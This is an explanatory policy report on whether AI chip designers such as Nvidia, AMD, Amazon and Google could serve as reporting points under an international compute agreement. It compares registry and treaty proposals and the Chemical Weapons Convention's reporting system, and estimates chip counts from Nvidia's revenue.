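# AI chip designers as reporting points under an international compute agreement

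## Who designs, makes and buys AI chips, and what a designer could report

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Most companies that design these chips own no factories. They order from a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, makes most advanced AI chips.

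An international compute agreement would limit or monitor the computing power used for AI. The idea starts from the fact that anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips have to be made in a factory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power suits regulation because large AI projects need thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of electricity, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, chips can be counted, and a few companies dominate the key steps of the supply chain. One policy the paper explores is an international registry of AI chips and their owners.

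They also wrote that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", but "easily" is too strong, at least for outsiders. The research organization Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and the top of most ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* is about twice the bottom. A government that wanted a better number would have to get it from someone with records. Designers are an obvious place to start because there are few of them and each knows roughly what it ordered.

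Reporting means declaring data about chips to a government or an international body, and a reporting point is a company or site that must do so. A cap is a binding limit on the number of chips produced or on their total computing power. A designer can report from its own records, but keeping output under a cap requires control over production, and a designer has only partial control.

### The state of US-China talks

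No compute agreement is in force. The United States and China have talked about AI several times in 2026, but neither has announced any joint accounting of chips.

When Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September, they agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. This is item seven in the official Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which does not mention chips. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would notify to the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warned that dialogue "cannot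 be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An international body that collected chip declarations from both countries would be hard to reconcile with that position.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said their countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,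 2026).

Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes fresh friction at the Shenzhen meeting over US restrictions on advanced AI chips. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, which is not its best chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under license. Washington sets that limit alone, through export controls. The limit does not give either government a count of the other's chips.

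### From architecture to data center

A GPU in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the company launched in 2024, starts as a design. Engineers first settle the architecture, including which arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory, and how the parts connect. Physical design then turns the architecture into a layout that a factory can manufacture. Nvidia does this work itself, but other designers outsource some of it. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Google designs the high-level architecture of its TPU and leaves the physical design to Broadcom, a design-service firm. Amazon acquired a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and also works with the outside firms Marvell and Alchip. Only files and contracts exist at this stage, but a regulator could learn from them that a chip program exists and that somebody should be asked for its numbers.

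The first quantity comes from the factory order. Nvidia orders Blackwell chips from TSMC in its own name, so each company has a record of the order, and an inspector could compare the two records. Broadcom orders Google's TPUs from TSMC and then sells them to Google, so an inspector who searched TSMC's order book for Google's name could miss them.

TSMC now holds the silicon. It processes wafers, thin discs that each carry many copies of the design, and cuts them into individual pieces called dies. Some dies fail, and the share that work, the yield, varies with die size and manufacturing process, so the number of wafers ordered gives only an approximate count of chips. TSMC can say how many wafers it processed, but outsiders have to assume a yield, as You and colleagues do when they estimate what a TPU costs to make.

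To become an AI chip, a working die must be joined to high-bandwidth memory, which comes from specialist memory makers. A packaging plant does this. For many AI chips, TSMC also does the packaging, using a process it calls CoWoS. The finished chip, called a package, may hold several dies and their memory. The packaging plant is the first place where anyone can count finished chips. Outsiders can also use packaging data to estimate how many chips a designer will get. In early 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to estimate that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year, a figure that You and colleagues now consider too low. The method gives a rough check on a designer's declaration, but it could not settle a dispute over ten or twenty percent.

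Then Nvidia sells the GPU, often to a company that will resell it. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, defines direct customers as those that buy from Nvidia itself, including distributors, server manufacturers, cloud companies, AI model makers and system integrators. Indirect customers buy Nvidia's products through one of these. A server manufacturer such as Dell or Supermicro mounts the GPUs in a machine and sells the machine. One 2023 estimate, cited by You and colleagues, is that servers Nvidia itself packaged around the H100, the chip before Blackwell, made up only about 20% of its data center revenue. Blackwell chips mostly ship in larger units, because Nvidia built the platform around a design that joins 72 GPUs to 36 ordinary processors.

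From here on, the designer's own records are less complete. Nvidia's invoice identifies the server manufacturer, and the manufacturer's invoice identifies the next buyer. A full chain of custody, meaning a record of every party that has held the chip, would require combining the records of several companies in several countries. In the same note to its accounts, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. That Nvidia had to estimate this share suggests its sales records do not establish who ends up with the chips.

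The last step is installation in a data center, after which the owner's inventory is the best record of the chip. Installation can lag behind delivery because owners take delivery before they have racks and power ready. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on. The owner may also not be the user. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs much of its work on chips that Amazon owns, and Nvidia's cloud service runs mostly on chips that Nvidia has sold and then rents back. An agreement would have to specify whether reports must identify a chip's owner or its user, and a designer that has sold the chip may be unable to identify either.

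### Dies, packages and H100-equivalents

Even an honest declaration can be off by a factor of two if nobody has defined the unit. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that six million Blackwell GPUs had shipped outside China through October. As You and colleagues point out, each Blackwell package holds two dies, and Huang was counting each die as a GPU. Most buyers count packages, and there were three million of those. A reporting form would have to ask for the number of packages and the number of dies in each.

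Chips also differ enormously in power. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any chip's computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. By its estimate about 1.5 Trainium2 chips equal one H100. Amazon says it had a million Trainium2 chips online by the end of 2025, so in H100-equivalents that is

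1,000,000 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 670,000.

Two companies could each truthfully declare "one million chips" while one had more than three times the other's computing power. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips have roughly the computing power of 2.3 million H100s, while about sixteen of its old TPU v3 chips match one H100.

The unit is based on specifications, and real performance can fall short of them for reasons that differ from chip to chip. Using a different number format can also change the ratios, although Epoch AI thinks this rarely matters much. A designer should therefore declare packages by model, so that whoever receives the declaration can convert them to the unit, and convert them again if the parties later agree on a better measure.

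### Merchant chips and in-house chips

Nvidia and AMD design merchant chips, which are chips for sale to other companies. Every sale produces an invoice, and because both companies are publicly traded, they report some of this revenue in public accounts. Nvidia took in $111 billion from its data center computing products between February and October 2025. An outsider can divide revenue by an estimated price to get a usable estimate of the number of chips sold, which is essentially what Epoch AI does.

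An in-house chip is one a company designs for its own data centers. Amazon, for example, designs Trainium, pays for its manufacture, installs it and rents out its computing time. Because Amazon owns the chip throughout, there may never be a sales record. The Trainium revenue Amazon reports is rent, which depends on how many chips there are, how busy they are and what Amazon charges. Supplier invoices and Amazon's own inventory records exist, but they are private.

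Google's arrangement creates more records, because Broadcom sells it the finished TPUs and so has a record of the sales. But Broadcom publishes its custom-chip revenue only as a total across customers, and Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys.

Spending is also a poor substitute for a chip count. By Huang's figures, an H100 or H200 sells for about $25,000 on average, so a billion dollars buys some 40,000 of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon around $4,000, so the same billion buys Amazon 250,000 chips, equivalent to about 167,000 H100s. Part of the gap is Nvidia's profit margin, which its customers pay and Amazon avoids. A reporting threshold in dollars would therefore apply to merchant chips at a much lower level of computing power than to in-house chips.

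A company that keeps its chips knows where they are. Amazon could in principle declare how many it has, which models they are and which buildings they are in. Nvidia can report precisely what it sold, but has much less precise information about where the chips went. A designer that keeps its chips can also start selling them. Google has decided to sell TPUs directly to outside customers, including Anthropic, with deliveries expected to begin in 2026. Some TPUs will then have invoices and buyers, and Google's own inventory will no longer cover all of them.

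### Six questions for every designer

How useful a designer would be as a reporting point depends on six questions, and the answers differ for Nvidia, Amazon and a Chinese designer.

1. **How many chips did the designer have made?** The answer should be in packages, by model. The foundry and the packaging plant should have figures that match.
2. **How many has it shipped?** The difference is stock, and it can be large. AMD took an $800 million charge in 2025 after US export controls hit a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. A declaration of sales alone would leave out chips in a warehouse, and those can still be sold or used later.
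3. **Who bought them first?** For a merchant chip this is on the invoice. For an in-house chip the buyer and the designer may be the same company.
4. **Who holds them now, and where?** This is what a chip registry would record. A merchant designer would need its customers, and their customers, to keep telling it about resales and moves.
5. **Can an outsider check?** Supplier records and published accounts help, and for very large sites so do satellite images, which Epoch AI used to track Amazon's data centers. Access is a problem of its own, since order volumes are commercial secrets and Sastry and colleagues list leaks of such information among the risks of regulating computing power.
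6. **Can the designer stop production?** A designer can cancel its orders, but wafers may already be in process, and the foundry can offer the freed capacity to somebody else. This question matters little for reporting. For a cap it is the main one.

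## Who would report under draft treaties and proposed chip registries

The registry designs and treaty drafts that researchers have published since 2023 differ on which companies should report. Most would count chips at the factory and get their locations from the final owner. A designer such as Nvidia would report as a seller, between those two stages, or not at all.

### A ledger that starts at the factory

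Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that inspectors enforce rules on AI training by examining a random sample of a company's chips. This fails if the company can leave chips off the list from which the sample is drawn. A company that owns 100,000 chips and declares 90,000 can do forbidden training on the other 10,000, and inspectors will never sample them. The scheme therefore needs a directory of who owns every AI chip, and that directory cannot rely on the owners' own declarations.

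Shavit's proposed chain of custody begins at the fab, the factory that processes wafers. In 2023, fewer than two dozen fabs could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, the range that efficient training chips need. An international consortium of governments would monitor their production lines. The wafers would then go to cutting and packaging plants, which are less concentrated, so each holder would have to pass them on securely. If wafers or dies (the individual chips cut from them) went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. A directory would link each chip's unique ID to its final owner, who would have to report resales and damaged chips.

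Under Shavit's plan, no company reports as a designer. Nvidia would answer for chips while it held them, but its job as a designer would be to build chips that make inspection possible. Each chip must have an ID that nobody can alter and must run only signed firmware. Outsiders should be able to examine the security design, because a government that distrusts an American designer will also distrust a log kept by that designer's hardware. Many chips that companies had already bought by 2023 lack these features, which leaves a gap in the plan.

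A year later, Sastry and colleagues described a simpler system. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a ledger, and auditors would check it for diverted chips. Cloud companies would also help to track chips. Nvidia would report as a seller. Amazon keeps its Trainium chips, so it would have no transfer to report after delivery, and the ledger would depend on the factory's entry and Amazon's records as an end user. A factory might also report fewer chips than it made. Sastry and colleagues call the unreported chips "ghost chips" and think this is unlikely in practice. Inspectors could look for them by putting instruments on the manufacturing equipment, or by searching purchase records for materials the factory had not declared.

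### How many companies would have to report

A chip registry is cheaper to run if few companies report to it. In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, an early 2024 report for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng (2024) expected that the US government could register high-end AI chips by working with two or three American vendors. Nvidia and AMD then had more than 95% of the market. Cheng acknowledged that dozens of other organizations designed AI chips, but excluded most of them because they kept their chips and sold cloud access.

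Covering only chips that are sold was reasonable for a policy against smuggling, which was the immediate purpose. It would not work for a compute agreement, which has to count all computing power, including in chips that are never sold. It would leave out Amazon's million Trainium2 chips and the in-house chips at Google, Microsoft and Meta.

Cheng wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers US export controls, to run the scheme. Resales abroad were the hard part because US law had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves, and the US government would have had to threaten them with exclusion from American supply chains. Two measures it has pursued since then call for narrower reports, and neither would produce a count of the world's chips. Under a January 2026 policy, exporters of certain chips certify to BIS how their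 China sales compare with their US sales, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. The Chip Security Act would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill was still going through Congress when Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) appeared.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that an international registry cover at least six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. All except TSMC design AI chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also own large numbers of chips, so each could report both what it had made and what it holds. The list omits AMD and Broadcom, which places Google's TPU orders, and it includes no Chinese companies. Belfield thought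 an agreement among US allies was more likely than one that included China, and proposed withholding advanced chips from countries that did not comply. An agreement between the United States and China would need a different list.

Belfield would add a chain of custody with random audits, from fabs to data centers. Inspectors need not check every chip, because anyone who wants to train a leading model has to divert a great many of them. The arithmetic bears this out for large diversions. If 1% of the chips on a register are not where they should be, a check of 300 chips at random finds at least one of the missing ones with probability

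1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

On a register of a million chips, that is a diversion of 10,000. If only 1,000 chips have been diverted, the same check detects it about a quarter of the time, and inspectors need to draw about 3,000 chips to restore the 95% chance of detection. Sampling the register cannot find a chip that was never on it, so the audits are worth little unless the count at the start of the supply chain is right.

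*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a "Compute Pause Button", proposes the fullest company reporting. Chip manufacturers, fabs and semiconductor suppliers would send an international body their production volumes, technical specifications and sales records. Inspectors would compare these with fab logs, customs papers and the purchase data of large cloud companies. A separate chain-of-custody database would track each finished chip by serial number and record its owner, location and declared use.

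The plan requires every manufacturer of a qualifying chip to register its facilities and report volumes and destinations, but it does not make clear whether "manufacturer" includes companies that only design chips. Nvidia has no chip factory to register, though it has the specifications and sales records. Journalists call both Nvidia and TSMC "chipmakers", so a treaty that used that word without defining it could lead each company to leave the reporting to the other.

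### Article VI of the draft superintelligence treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), contains a draft treaty with numbered articles and deadlines. Under the draft, a coalition led by the US and China would stop the development of AI that far exceeds human ability. Existing AI services could continue on monitored chips.

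States do the reporting in this draft. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must submit a register of every chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, and serial numbers where available. States must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own borders, and the agreement's technical body has to approve the move.

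Those rules are in Article V. Article VI covers new chips and is meant to let inspectors follow each one from the factory to its installation in a declared facility. The technical body coordinates monitoring of all plants that make, or might be making, AI chips. Monitoring starts with the fabrication of high-bandwidth memory and logic chips (the processors themselves) and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. An annex, not yet written, would define an AI chip and specify the monitoring methods.

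Under paragraph 2, AI chip production halts where tracking is not feasible or not in place, until the technical body declares the arrangements acceptable. A plant that kept inspectors out would have to stop making AI chips, regardless of who had ordered them.

The article also sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between member states and a presumption of denial for sales to anyone else. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between member states, need consensus on an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because, they argue, AI chips last only a few years, while a country that built up its factories and then withdrew from the agreement could keep producing chips.

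Paragraph 7 lets the council cap annual production of AI chips at a level that allows for replacing aging chips and for modest growth. The paragraph has no rule for dividing the cap among designers. Sastry and colleagues had already considered a quota of this kind. They expected it to raise prices and discourage investment in factories, and thought that powerful chip companies might persistently oppose it.

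Scher and colleagues point out that the production to be monitored is concentrated: TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, probably only two or three plants run the process behind most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. They also cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors at the gates of former missile plants could weigh departing vehicles and x-ray some of them. They concede that chips are harder to inspect, because the outside of a chip shows little of what it can do, but they think inspectors could easily tell today's AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and specialized arithmetic units. Both claims can be true if inspectors can look inside the package. But telling an AI chip from a phone chip is much easier than establishing how many H100s it equals.

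### What a designer's records would add

Article VI does not make any chip designer's offices monitored sites. Scher and colleagues mention that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, but only to show how narrow the supply chain is.

Other proposals have the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, including the Pause Button plan and the superintelligence treaty, and has no category for declarations by designers. In its table, six of the eight proposals include production tracking and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include inspections of fabs and two a production cap. These counts are a little rough, because the table lists no location registry for the Pause Button plan, although the plan describes one and Koopmanschap helped to write it. With that correction, all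 eight have a registry.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking from the fab onward to be enough to control new chips, because governments could halt production at a handful of plants as a fallback. They considered only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles. On their view, a designer's count of new chips would be redundant, which is mostly right if inspectors have full access to every fab and packaging plant.

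The designer has the specifications that inspectors need to convert a count of chip packages into H100-equivalents. It can also identify chips that another company ordered on its behalf, as Broadcom does for Google.

A designer's figures also give inspectors a second count from a company with different reasons to lie. Suppose a fab's records imply enough working dies for 1.05 million packages, the packaging plant records 1.02 million finished ones, and the designer declares that it received 900,000. Ordinary scrap could account for the 30,000 lost in packaging, but the 120,000 packages that left the plant and were not declared by the designer would need an explanation. Inspectors with only the factory's records would not see that second gap.

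The records matter most for chips that already exist. Inspectors who start work at TSMC when an agreement takes effect will not see chips that have already left. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty cannot just wait for new chips to far outnumber existing ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and owners it could not identify. Satellites would not find all of these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellite detection is reliable only for sites of about 10 megawatts or more, which is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

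Investigators could start with old invoices from Nvidia and AMD. Many would lead only to a server manufacturer, but having a list of first buyers is much better than searching every warehouse.

### How chemical companies report to an international body

Companies already report sensitive production data to an international body under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers the convention. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) sets out each state's duty to make annual declarations about relevant chemicals and facilities.

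Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical company reports to a national authority, which submits the country's declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The British authority gets its information from about 350 organizations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. That is many times the number of companies that design AI chips in significant quantities, so the volume of paperwork should not be an obstacle.

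For chips, Nvidia could report to BIS or a similar agency in such a system, and the US government would report to the international body. Including TSMC would be harder because Taiwan is not a member of the convention, and China would be unlikely to accept Taiwan as a separate party to a compute agreement. Governments would need a special arrangement for TSMC, the most important foundry in the world. American designers could report their TSMC orders through the US government without one, which is a practical argument for using designers as reporting points that the registry proposals overlook.

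The convention's timetable would be too slow for chips. States declare past activity within 90 days of the end of the year and planned activity 60 days before the year begins, according to a schedule from NACWC, India's national authority. A sale in January 2027 might therefore not appear in a declaration until the end of March 2028, when the designer could already have launched a new generation of chips.

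Britain submitted its declaration for 2023 on March 19, 2024, well before the deadline, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. By the end of 2024, 88 states had submitted declarations for 2023, 68 of them (77%) on time (OPCW, 2025). A compute agreement with a 90-day reporting cycle would need a higher on-time rate, though it would involve far fewer countries.

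The declaration of planned activity is worth copying. Designers order chips well ahead of delivery, so they could declare what they expect to receive in the coming year. Inspectors could then compare the plan with the foundry's output, and a government would learn before the chips were made that a designer was about to exceed a cap.

The OPCW also checks declarations on site. The OPCW (2025) reports 200 inspections of industrial facilities in 2024, which took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 each. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, and Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled, includes nerve agents. Of the 200 inspections, 63 were at facilities that handle scheduled chemicals and 137 were at plants that make other chemicals.

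Chemical inspectors visit the sites where the chemicals are. The equivalent sites for AI chips are fabs, packaging plants and data centers, because a designer's offices contain mainly designs and accounts. An agreement that relied on designers alone would have declarations but very little to inspect. Amazon and Google are partial exceptions, since they have data centers full of chips they designed.

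The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows a challenge inspection, in which one member state demands access to a suspicious site in another. No member state requested one in 2024. Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections in their draft treaty, but the chemical weapons precedent is a reason not to rely on them for routine checks.

When a scheduled chemical crosses a border, the exporting and importing states both declare it, and their figures do not always agree. The problem is persistent enough that the OPCW's annual report has a section on transfer discrepancies. In October 2024, 16 member states sent people to a workshop in Madrid to share ways of resolving them (OPCW, 2025). Britain, Germany and the United States were among them, so the problem also affects states with strong administrations.

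Chip declarations would also differ for innocent reasons. A server that leaves Taiwan in December and reaches Texas in January is exported in one year and imported in the next. One company may count dies while another counts packages, or a seller may record the country where the buyer has its headquarters while the buyer records the country of delivery. An agreement would need common definitions, a tolerance for small differences, and a procedure for resolving larger ones that does not start with an accusation.

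### Customer names and trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a Confidentiality Annex to protect chemical companies' secrets. A state can designate the information it supplies as confidential, and OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. Eight states have declared chemical weapons, and the OPCW still calls one of them only "a State Party", at that country's request, but it publishes a combined tonnage that includes that country's weapons. An agency for AI chips could likewise publish each country's total in H100-equivalents and keep customers and orders secret.

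Chip companies would still have reason to worry about leaks. A rival could use Nvidia's orders for next year to work out how much packaging capacity was left to buy, and its list of Nvidia's customers to see which AI companies were expanding. Sastry and colleagues warned that a regulator with detailed reports on computing use would attract commercial and government spies, and that even an employee who moved from the regulator to a competing firm could do damage. Similar objections have helped defeat verification before. Belfield recounts that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets.

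During the 2021 chip shortage, a US Commerce Department request for data led to an argument in the chip industry over customer secrets. The department asked companies along the supply chain, including designers, for data on their inventories, backlogs and delivery times. It also asked sellers to name the three largest customers for each of their top products. Replies were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government had other tools if companies did not cooperate.

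The request caused alarm in Taiwan and South Korea, where companies feared exposing their customers. TSMC replied in November and said it had disclosed no customer-specific data. A registry that only counted packages by model could work without such data, but a chain of custody has to record who bought the chips, so governments would have to make that disclosure compulsory.

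## Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips to others

Nvidia already reports its sales to shareholders every quarter, in dollars. For the three months that ended on October 25, 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, slightly more than twice that of the same quarter of 2025. Data center products brought in $107.6 billion, of which $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) and $47.5 billion from all other data center customers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the filing. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no sales of data center computing products to China.

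These accounts do not show how many chips Nvidia has sold, a number it does not regularly publish. It also does not name its largest customers. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue but let it withhold the name, so Nvidia's filings refer to "Customer A" and "Customer B". *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* warns against assuming that these customers are Microsoft and Meta, because the often-repeated figure that four customers account for 46% of Nvidia's revenue refers to direct customers. A direct customer can be a manufacturer that builds servers for somebody else.

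The best unit totals for Nvidia's chip sales came from remarks in late 2025 by Jensen Huang, then its chief executive. He said that Nvidia had sold four million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) for $100 billion, and six million Blackwell chips, both outside China. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). No rule requires Kress or a permanent successor to update those totals.

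### From revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many chips the company sells. It starts with revenue from computing products, leaving out the cables and switches that connect chips. It splits that revenue among chip generations, mostly based on what Nvidia's executives tell investors each quarter. Then it divides each generation's revenue by an estimated price per chip.

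In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia had about $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, then its newest generation. Epoch AI's price range for the first Blackwell chips is $33,000 to $42,000. At the top price Nvidia sold

$11 billion ÷ $42,000 ≈ 260,000 chips,

and at the bottom price

$11 billion ÷ $33,000 ≈ 330,000 chips.

The price is the weakest part of the calculation. Most Blackwells ship in racks of 72. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of the rack's price pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately, and some may go to the company that assembled the rack. Epoch AI settled on $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU and then widened the range at both ends, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

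Huang's totals offer a way to test the method. For Hopper, they imply an average price of

$100 billion ÷ 4 million = $25,000.

But Epoch AI adds up about $126 billion in Hopper revenue from the quarterly accounts. At $25,000 each, that would be five million chips, too many to round down to four million. At $30,000, it would be 4.2 million, which Huang might well have rounded to four. Epoch AI's full model gives 4.3 million. Some of the revenue could have come from server parts, software or a cheaper data center chip that the model leaves out. So even for the chip with the best evidence on price, the average price is uncertain by about $5,000.

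The model fits Blackwell less well. Huang's figure of six million counts dies, which makes three million packages. The model gives 2.54 million packages, about 15% fewer. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because 2.54 million packages would be about five million dies and Huang said six million. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper or assumed prices that were slightly too high.

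The second explanation is plausible. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, its 2.54 million packages would have brought in about $100 billion, or $39,000 each. If Nvidia
had sold three million packages for the same total, the average would be about $33,000. HSBC's analysts estimated $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU for the boards that go into these racks, which makes $33,000 a reasonable price, though $39,000 is reasonable too.

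Nvidia's accounts are only a rough check on its declarations. If Nvidia sold three million Blackwells but declared 2.54 million, its audited revenue would still be correct, and the average price implied by the declaration would look a little high but not suspicious. The missing 460,000 packages would far exceed the 16 H100-equivalents at which the draft superintelligence treaty would make states register a cluster. The accounts would expose a declaration that was wrong by half, but inspectors would need records from the foundry and the packaging plants to catch smaller lies.

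The same method gives a rough estimate of Nvidia's current output. Computing products have made up 80 to 85% of its data center revenue in recent years, and that share of the quarter's $107.6 billion would be $86 billion to $91 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell Ultra, the version that made up most Blackwell sales by late 2025, sells for $38,000 to $49,000 per package. If all the computing revenue came from Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia sold between 1.8 and 2.4 million packages that quarter. The true mix is different, because older Blackwells may still be selling and the next generation, Vera Rubin, has begun to ship. An outsider's estimate of quarterly sales is therefore now uncertain by at least 600,000 packages, and Nvidia could remove that uncertainty by publishing how many it sold.

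### What a reporting form would have to define

A chip count would be useful only if everyone counted the same unit, and even specialists confuse dies with packages. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) states that it counts the newer Nvidia chips by die, so that one NVL72 rack equals 72 GPUs, but a Blackwell NVL72 rack holds 72 packages and 144 dies. Nvidia has added to the confusion by announcing the Vera Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, which counts dies, and now selling it as the NVL72, which counts packages.

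A form would also have to specify when a chip counts as sold. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the data center that will use the chips may not receive them until later. Installation then takes more weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that, assuming a one-quarter lag, only about 16 million were running. Even if both reported accurately, a country that declared installed chips would therefore report about a fifth less than one that declared purchases.

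Reporting periods matter more than they would in a slower business. Nvidia's last quarter ended on October 25, almost four weeks after the calendar quarter. At the quarter's average daily rate, Nvidia took in about $30 billion from data center products in those 25 days. That is roughly half a million packages at Blackwell Ultra prices, and someone carelessly comparing Nvidia's records with a foundry's calendar-quarter records could mistake them for a discrepancy. Nvidia's quarters also vary in length. Its revenue forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter is 12% above the last, but secwatch.observer notes that the quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would therefore rise only about 4%.

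The existing figures also have gaps in scope. Huang's totals left out China. Epoch AI leaves out gaming GPUs and chips for cars, and it counts sales of the L40, a lower-grade data center GPU, as zero because so little information is available. These choices are sensible for a research project, but under a treaty, excluded chips would be an obvious bulk purchase for anyone trying to evade it.

If the form also covered planned output, it would have to ask for the planned number of packages of each model too. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, but the dollar total does not show how many chips its suppliers will produce.

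### Where Nvidia's knowledge of the buyer ends

Nvidia sells directly to some users and to server builders such as Super Micro and Dell. It also sells through distributors, which usually supply resellers and rarely deal with the final customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a market with only a few large distributors (notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) but a great many small resellers worldwide. It concludes that following the paper trail of every chip would not be feasible.

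Nvidia knows more about its biggest customers' purchases than its invoices show. In several quarters, its executives have told investors that large cloud companies bring in about half of data center revenue. Epoch AI argues that this share must include chips the cloud companies bought through server builders, because so much Nvidia hardware is sold through intermediaries that direct purchases alone could hardly reach half. If that is right, Nvidia tracks its largest indirect customers well enough to estimate what they buy. It probably does not know what the small customers of resellers buy, and a buyer trying to hide its purchases would be one of those customers.

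Nvidia has changed the categories it uses for its large customers. For most of 2025 it gave a share for "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta because Meta has no cloud business. For the quarter that ended in January 2026 it gave a share for "hyperscalers", which Kress said on the earnings call meant the top five. Both shares were around 50%, but the second group had an extra member, so treating them as the same series would hide a fall in the hyperscalers' share.

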